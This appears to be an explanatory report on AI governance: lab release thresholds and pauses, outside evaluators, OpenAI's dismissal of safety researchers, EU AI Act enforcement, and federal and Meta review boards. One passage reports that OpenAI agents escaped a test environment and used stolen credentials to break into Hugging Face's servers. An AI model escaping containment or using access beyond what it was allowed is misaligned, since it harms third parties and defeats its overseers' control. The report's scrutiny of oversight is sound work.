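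In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold depends on the overall pace of progress. If AI tools made research much faster but progress from other sources slowed enough to cancel the gain, the model would not cross the threshold, because the company wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. That definition is defensible, but crossing the threshold is also what makes outside review mandatory when the public version of the report omits too much for readers to judge the risk. AI could therefore do a very large share of Anthropic's research without triggering a mandatory review.

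The companies can reply that their staff have the expertise, know how they trained the model, and can test it months before anyone else sees it. Tests also go out of date quickly. In 2024, Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often. An outside body that wrote specific tests into its rules might require outdated ones.

This is a good argument for letting companies run the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide which results are acceptable. Drug companies run their own trials, but a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. Anthropic concedes much of this point in its policy, which states that the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

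### Anthropic's pause

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. Anthropic also delayed training, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Two months earlier, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should improve its models more slowly so that risk prevention can catch up.

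The pause is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a product it could sell. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. A chief executive who takes the risks seriously can also act faster than a committee that has to wait for its next meeting.

The pause is weaker evidence of independence. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is one of the two people who approve releases under the Responsible Scaling Policy, so he can presumably help end the pause as well. The company firmly commits to delay only in narrow situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. In other cases it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing, so a less cautious chief executive could probably have carried on under the same policy.

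Better evidence would be a case where the chief executive wanted to release a model and someone else refused. None of the three companies appears to have published such a case.

Pausing general release also doesn't prevent harm from a model that the company is still testing. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of its framework. Approval before release would come too late to prevent an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, so a company also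 needs someone who can refuse an internal test or a training run.

### OpenAI's dismissals

OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not explain in detail what the researchers had done.

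The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. He replied that talking to METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

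The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, since its safety staff may know about security holes and unreleased models. A company that couldn't discipline careless sharing might soon stop telling outside evaluators anything useful. But evaluators also learn a lot from employees who speak freely. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement, which could happen even if the company's account is correct.

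The dispute shows that a company can dismiss the people who assess its models, and that outsiders then have little way to check the reason. It gives no direct evidence about how the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee makes decisions. OpenAI could reduce doubt about the reasons for the dismissals by letting the board's committee examine them and publish its conclusion, and by giving staff a written list of what they may share with an evaluator.

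California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger, whether to the authorities or to people in the company who can deal with it. The act does not list private evaluators such as METR among the people it protects.

### Evaluators and auditors

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outside experts to examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions. These experts should own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money.

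METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose these cuts, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

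Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, which is much better than removing material without saying so. But METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but can't check without seeing it.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and disclosing them helps. The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away.

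The US government has pushed for something similar across the industry. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The first deadlines, for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, fall on 31 December 2026. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company must by then form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

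The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. Each "will aim" for an independent committee of its board to have met by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline.

The deadlines are in an awkward order, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. Starting early could be useful if the auditor criticises the draft standards. But the company writes its own standards, so it could pass by making them undemanding. The published deadlines also don't give an auditor the power to delay a release.

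### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has powers that a company can't revoke. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, if necessary with independent experts and access to the source code. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

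These powers partly address the argument about access, because the law can require a company to provide it. Expertise is harder to obtain because the Commission competes with the companies for the same specialists.

The act also presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, and so needs stricter testing and security, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is crude, because a newer model can be more dangerous than an older one that needed more computing power, but companies can't revise it or avoid it by redefining what counts as dangerous.

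Companies still have a lot of discretion above that line. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, lets each developer define the level of risk it considers acceptable. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices, still based on its Preparedness Framework, fit the code and California's law. Unlike an ordinary reader, the Commission can question a company's reasoning and demand changes.

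The Commission does not approve models in advance, so a company can release one and defend the decision later. The AI Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. It may therefore not cover an accident during testing, even one that harms another company, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

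## Do governance boards stop or change risky deployments?

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but organisations such as hospitals and benefits offices decide with their governance boards whether to use one, and outsiders rarely see how they decide. US federal agencies are a partial exception, because they have to publish inventories of their AI uses. M-25-21 also gave them a year, until 3 April 2026, to put the required safeguards in place for each high-impact use or end it. Around the deadline, agencies withdrew a few systems, documented many others, and removed the high-impact label from several more.

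### The April 2026 deadline

Federal inventories for 2025 list 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of the high-impact uses. The 3,611 uses include early plans and retired systems. Agencies had deployed or were piloting only 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

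Government Executive reports that disclosed government AI use grew 105% over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports growth of nearly 70%, apparently because the two start from different totals for 2024. Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA, for example, went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to list research projects.

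For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and compared the answers with the inventories.

| Agency | What it did around the deadline | What was still missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them | Whether the four had failed a requirement |
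| Labor | Reported that it had paused or ended any use that fell short | How many uses that was |
| NASA | Reported that it had removed uses that fell short | An independent review of its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | An appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact | A reply to FedScoop's questions |
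| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Some safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no update | Any public account of compliance |

The VA's four withdrawals are among the clearest signs that the deadline changed anything, although they amount to only about 4% of its deployed high-impact uses. The 90 completed entries are weaker evidence, because somebody can fill in an entry about monitoring even if the monitoring is poor.

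Agencies made little use of waivers. FedScoop describes just one, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the tool's independent review, even though the department didn't classify it as high-impact and so shouldn't have needed a waiver. Agencies may find it more convenient to drop a tool's high-impact label, which frees them from all the safeguards, than to use a waiver, which they must renew every year.

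Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had by then filled in most of the safeguard fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses and retired two high-impact tools at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). One was the Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants with open cases were to disappear. The other screened résumés and had been in use only since January. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE as intended. If so, ICE had a good reason to drop it regardless of the deadline.

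Another change looks more like a way around the rules. ICE moved a tool that reads licence plates back to the pilot stage, although it had been operational since September 2025, and erased the tool's safeguard entries, which had all been marked "in-progress". The new label changed only the paperwork, unless ICE also cut the number of officers using the tool to fit the exemption for small pilots.

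FedScoop reported that in January ICE was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, before it had finished the impact assessment. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* found that the FBI had not completed an assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened between April and July to the Homeland Security systems with no documented safeguards. The department did not respond to FedScoop before publication.

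A 2023 study cited by Langevin gave reason to expect patchy compliance. It could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules. The inventories also don't identify who made each decision. A governance board may have pressed the VA to withdraw its four systems, or the systems' managers may have decided they weren't worth the extra work.

### Correction or escape?

An agency that takes the high-impact label off a system may be correcting a mistake. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) argues that agencies have interpreted the high-impact standard too cautiously in hiring, while the average federal hire takes 87 days. When a harmless tool is labeled high-impact, the staff who write its impact assessment have less time for a dangerous one.

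The Energy Department's two relabelled uses were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The new label is right if staff use Copilot to tidy up emails, but probably wrong if they use it to summarise safety reports used to decide whether an experiment goes ahead. FedScoop reported in 2025 that the department has a working group with a checklist for labelling decisions. The completed checklists could show which kind of use applies.

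Agencies across the government determined that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, about one for every four they classified as high-impact. Many said the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Wirtschafter considers that test extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, would find it easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her question is easier to answer, but it would also cover many trivial tools, such as software that sorts application forms by date.

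The Department of Health and Human Services shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether an AI use is labelled correctly. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found that the department labelled only two of nearly 450 uses high-impact, and neither was deployed. In 2024 the department listed a tool for handling reports about the safety of children released from its care. The tool was to recommend which reports staff should deal with first, and the department classed it as safety-impacting, the older term. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and the department determined that this use is not high-impact.

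If the department dropped the recommendations, it changed the system and the new label may be fair. But if the tool still affects the order in which staff read the reports, one about a child in danger could wait behind less urgent ones, and nobody would have to test how often that happens. The two-sentence published reason doesn't give enough detail to tell which is the case.

A useful record would show whether the agency changed the system or only its description, who made the decision, and what evidence they had. It would also keep the old entries. Customs and Border Protection took the high-impact label off an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the app's entry perhaps the most troubling in Homeland Security's update.

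For hiring tools, Kupor also wants the official's recorded reasons to cite the application documents, and his model text commits the agency to look again if an audit shows that the review isn't working as described.

If the housing agency claims that its officials decide from the file and not from the AI summary, it could test this by giving them 50 old cases with misleading summaries and 50 similar cases with no summaries. If they decide 46 correctly without summaries and 45 with misleading ones, the claim is believable. If they get only 30 right with misleading summaries, the summaries are changing many of the decisions, and the label should stay.

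The high-impact label also affects what the public can see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify common uses of commercial software on a form instead of describing each one, but they must report every high-impact use individually. A chatbot that loses the label could therefore drop out of the detailed inventory.

### Clinical chatbots that escaped review

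The VA classifies more of its uses as high-impact than most agencies do. Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) lists 215 high-impact uses and 152 others, with none in the "presumed but determined not" category. But the VA's inspector general found that clinicians used two widely available chatbots with patients' information, though neither chatbot had ever gone through the safeguards.

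VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other for use with two chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. The VA had no way to measure how often clinicians used the chatbots for clinical work.

The VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as high-impact, which required testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. A doctor who pasted a transcript into VA GPT could get a similar note without any of those protections.

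VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and emphasised each user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that a doctor can copy into a patient's record. The leaders' approach had some support in M-25-21, which tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, and one leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The VA also could not have assessed every question a doctor might type, but it could have assessed the common uses, such as drafting notes, and told staff which others to avoid.

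Without labels on AI-written notes, the VA can't easily trace errors back to a chatbot. The inspectors searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. That is poor evidence of safety, because staff may report a wrong dose as a medication error without knowing that a chatbot wrote the note. The inspectors therefore identified a risk but couldn't estimate how many patients it had affected.

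The same product can be low-risk when used differently. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They checked its output against the originals and concluded that this was not a high-impact use.

The VA's inspector general prompted changes that the department's own governance had not. After an early warning in January (VA OIG, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the department gave its patient safety centre a seat on a committee that assesses AI. It has since promised rules and testing for clinical use of the chatbots, with a target date of April 2027. Until then, the VA can meet every requirement for the uses it has labelled while clinicians keep using two tools that it hasn't assessed for clinical work.

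### Where the delays come from

Some organisations are slow to adopt useful AI tools for reasons other than their governance boards, which critics often worry cause delays. The Small Business Administration (SBA) paused all use of AI in March 2025 while it revised its policies. The pause was still in force in April 2026, except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects, according to GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress. The SBA's governance board can't have caused the delay, because it had still not met by September, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports.

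The pause didn't ensure careful review of the exceptions either. The SBA's inspector general found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency accepted all six resulting recommendations, including one to convene the board.

Staff at the Energy Department were waiting for new AI services to get through FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud software, so a faster governance board wouldn't help them. A hospital or agency can find out whether its board causes delays by recording when a team submits a proposal, when the file is complete, and when the board decides. If a proposal takes six months and the board has a complete file for only two weeks, the organization should look for the delay elsewhere.

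Boards can still fall behind. Suppose a board decides 10 proposals a month but receives 12. After a year, 24 are waiting, and a new proposal waits more than two months. If staff then decide five simple proposals a month themselves, the board receives only seven and clears the backlog in eight months.

One way to save the board a lot of repeated work is a *fast track*, where the board analyses a type of use once and then approves similar proposals quickly. Kupor does something like this for common hiring tools, though each agency still has to check its own workflow. However, a mistake in the shared analysis affects every proposal that relies on it.

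With *delegated approval*, a manager or product team decides within limits the board has set. They know the tool well, but they also want to launch it. With *automated screening*, software sorts the proposals or approves them itself. It applies the same rules every time, but it usually relies on information from the product team. A fast track seems the safest of these for high-impact uses, if someone outside the project confirms that the new use is similar.

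### Meta's automated reviews

Meta has combined delegated approval with automated screening. Until 2025, its staff reviewed nearly all new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate before launch. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision listing the risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team wants their opinion, but no longer by default.

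Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. The documents Allyn and Bond saw suggest a wider plan, since Meta was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice-president, later complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations", according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, and the company denied that it meant to replace human reviews.

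The strongest objection is that a team filling in the questionnaire won't report a risk it doesn't recognise, and the software may then classify the project as low-risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy.

Audits can find such mistakes if they check enough projects. Suppose software approves 900 projects and 27 of them have a serious problem. If auditors check a random 45, they have about a one-in-four chance of finding none of the 27. They would also find problems only after launch, unless Meta delayed launches until the audit was complete.

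In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation as automated systems took over routine work, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* says the affected teams seem to be those responsible for a 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which requires independent audits every other year until 2039. Those audits give outsiders some check on the new process.

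In March 2026, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products described AI as part of the core of the company's risk review programme (Protti, 2026, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*). It fills in documents, finds relevant legal requirements and flags possible problems during development. Protti writes that this makes reviews faster and more accurate and strengthens experts' decisions. That is plausible for legal requirements, which software can look up more reliably than a busy engineer, but harder to believe for harms that nobody has described before.

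Human approval did not prevent serious mistakes at Meta. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the company's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children and to produce false medical information. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine, called the passages about children erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

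The people who approved those rules had the seniority and presumably the expertise to reject them, so a fair comparison of human and automated review would measure both. Meta could run old proposals with known problems through each process and count how many each one stops.

### Bypassed boards and unpublished refusals

A board can't stop a project that never reaches it. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports an EY survey in which 47% of US AI decision-makers knew that their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. EY, a consultancy, sells advice on AI governance, so it benefits if companies are worried. The figure also counts organisations rather than projects, so a company that skipped one review out of 200 could count the same as one that skipped most of them.

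Other consultancy surveys have similar findings and weaknesses. CIO Dive reports that 85% of the 500 American technology leaders in another EY survey put speed to market ahead of AI governance. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports a Grant Thornton survey in which nearly eight in ten executives doubted that their company could pass an AI governance audit. These surveys make it hard to believe that bypassing is rare, but they don't show how many risky systems were deployed because of it.

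Evidence that boards work is even harder to find, because organisations rarely publish the projects they refuse or redesign. About 9% of the uses in the federal inventory (roughly 325) are retired, but agencies may have ended them because of risk, cost or an expired contract. A proposal that a board rejects at its first meeting may never enter the inventory. The public record therefore probably understates how often boards prevent harm, by an unknown amount.

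A low refusal rate is weak evidence of whether a board stops or changes risky deployments. A board that refuses none of 40 proposals might approve everything as submitted, or it might have sent 25 back for better tests and approved them only once they had improved. Each year a board could publish how many proposals it received, approved unchanged, changed and refused, with a short reason for each change or refusal and without naming the vendor. It should also count the proposals that teams withdrew, although these will be the hardest to interpret, since a team that expects a refusal may withdraw before the board meets.
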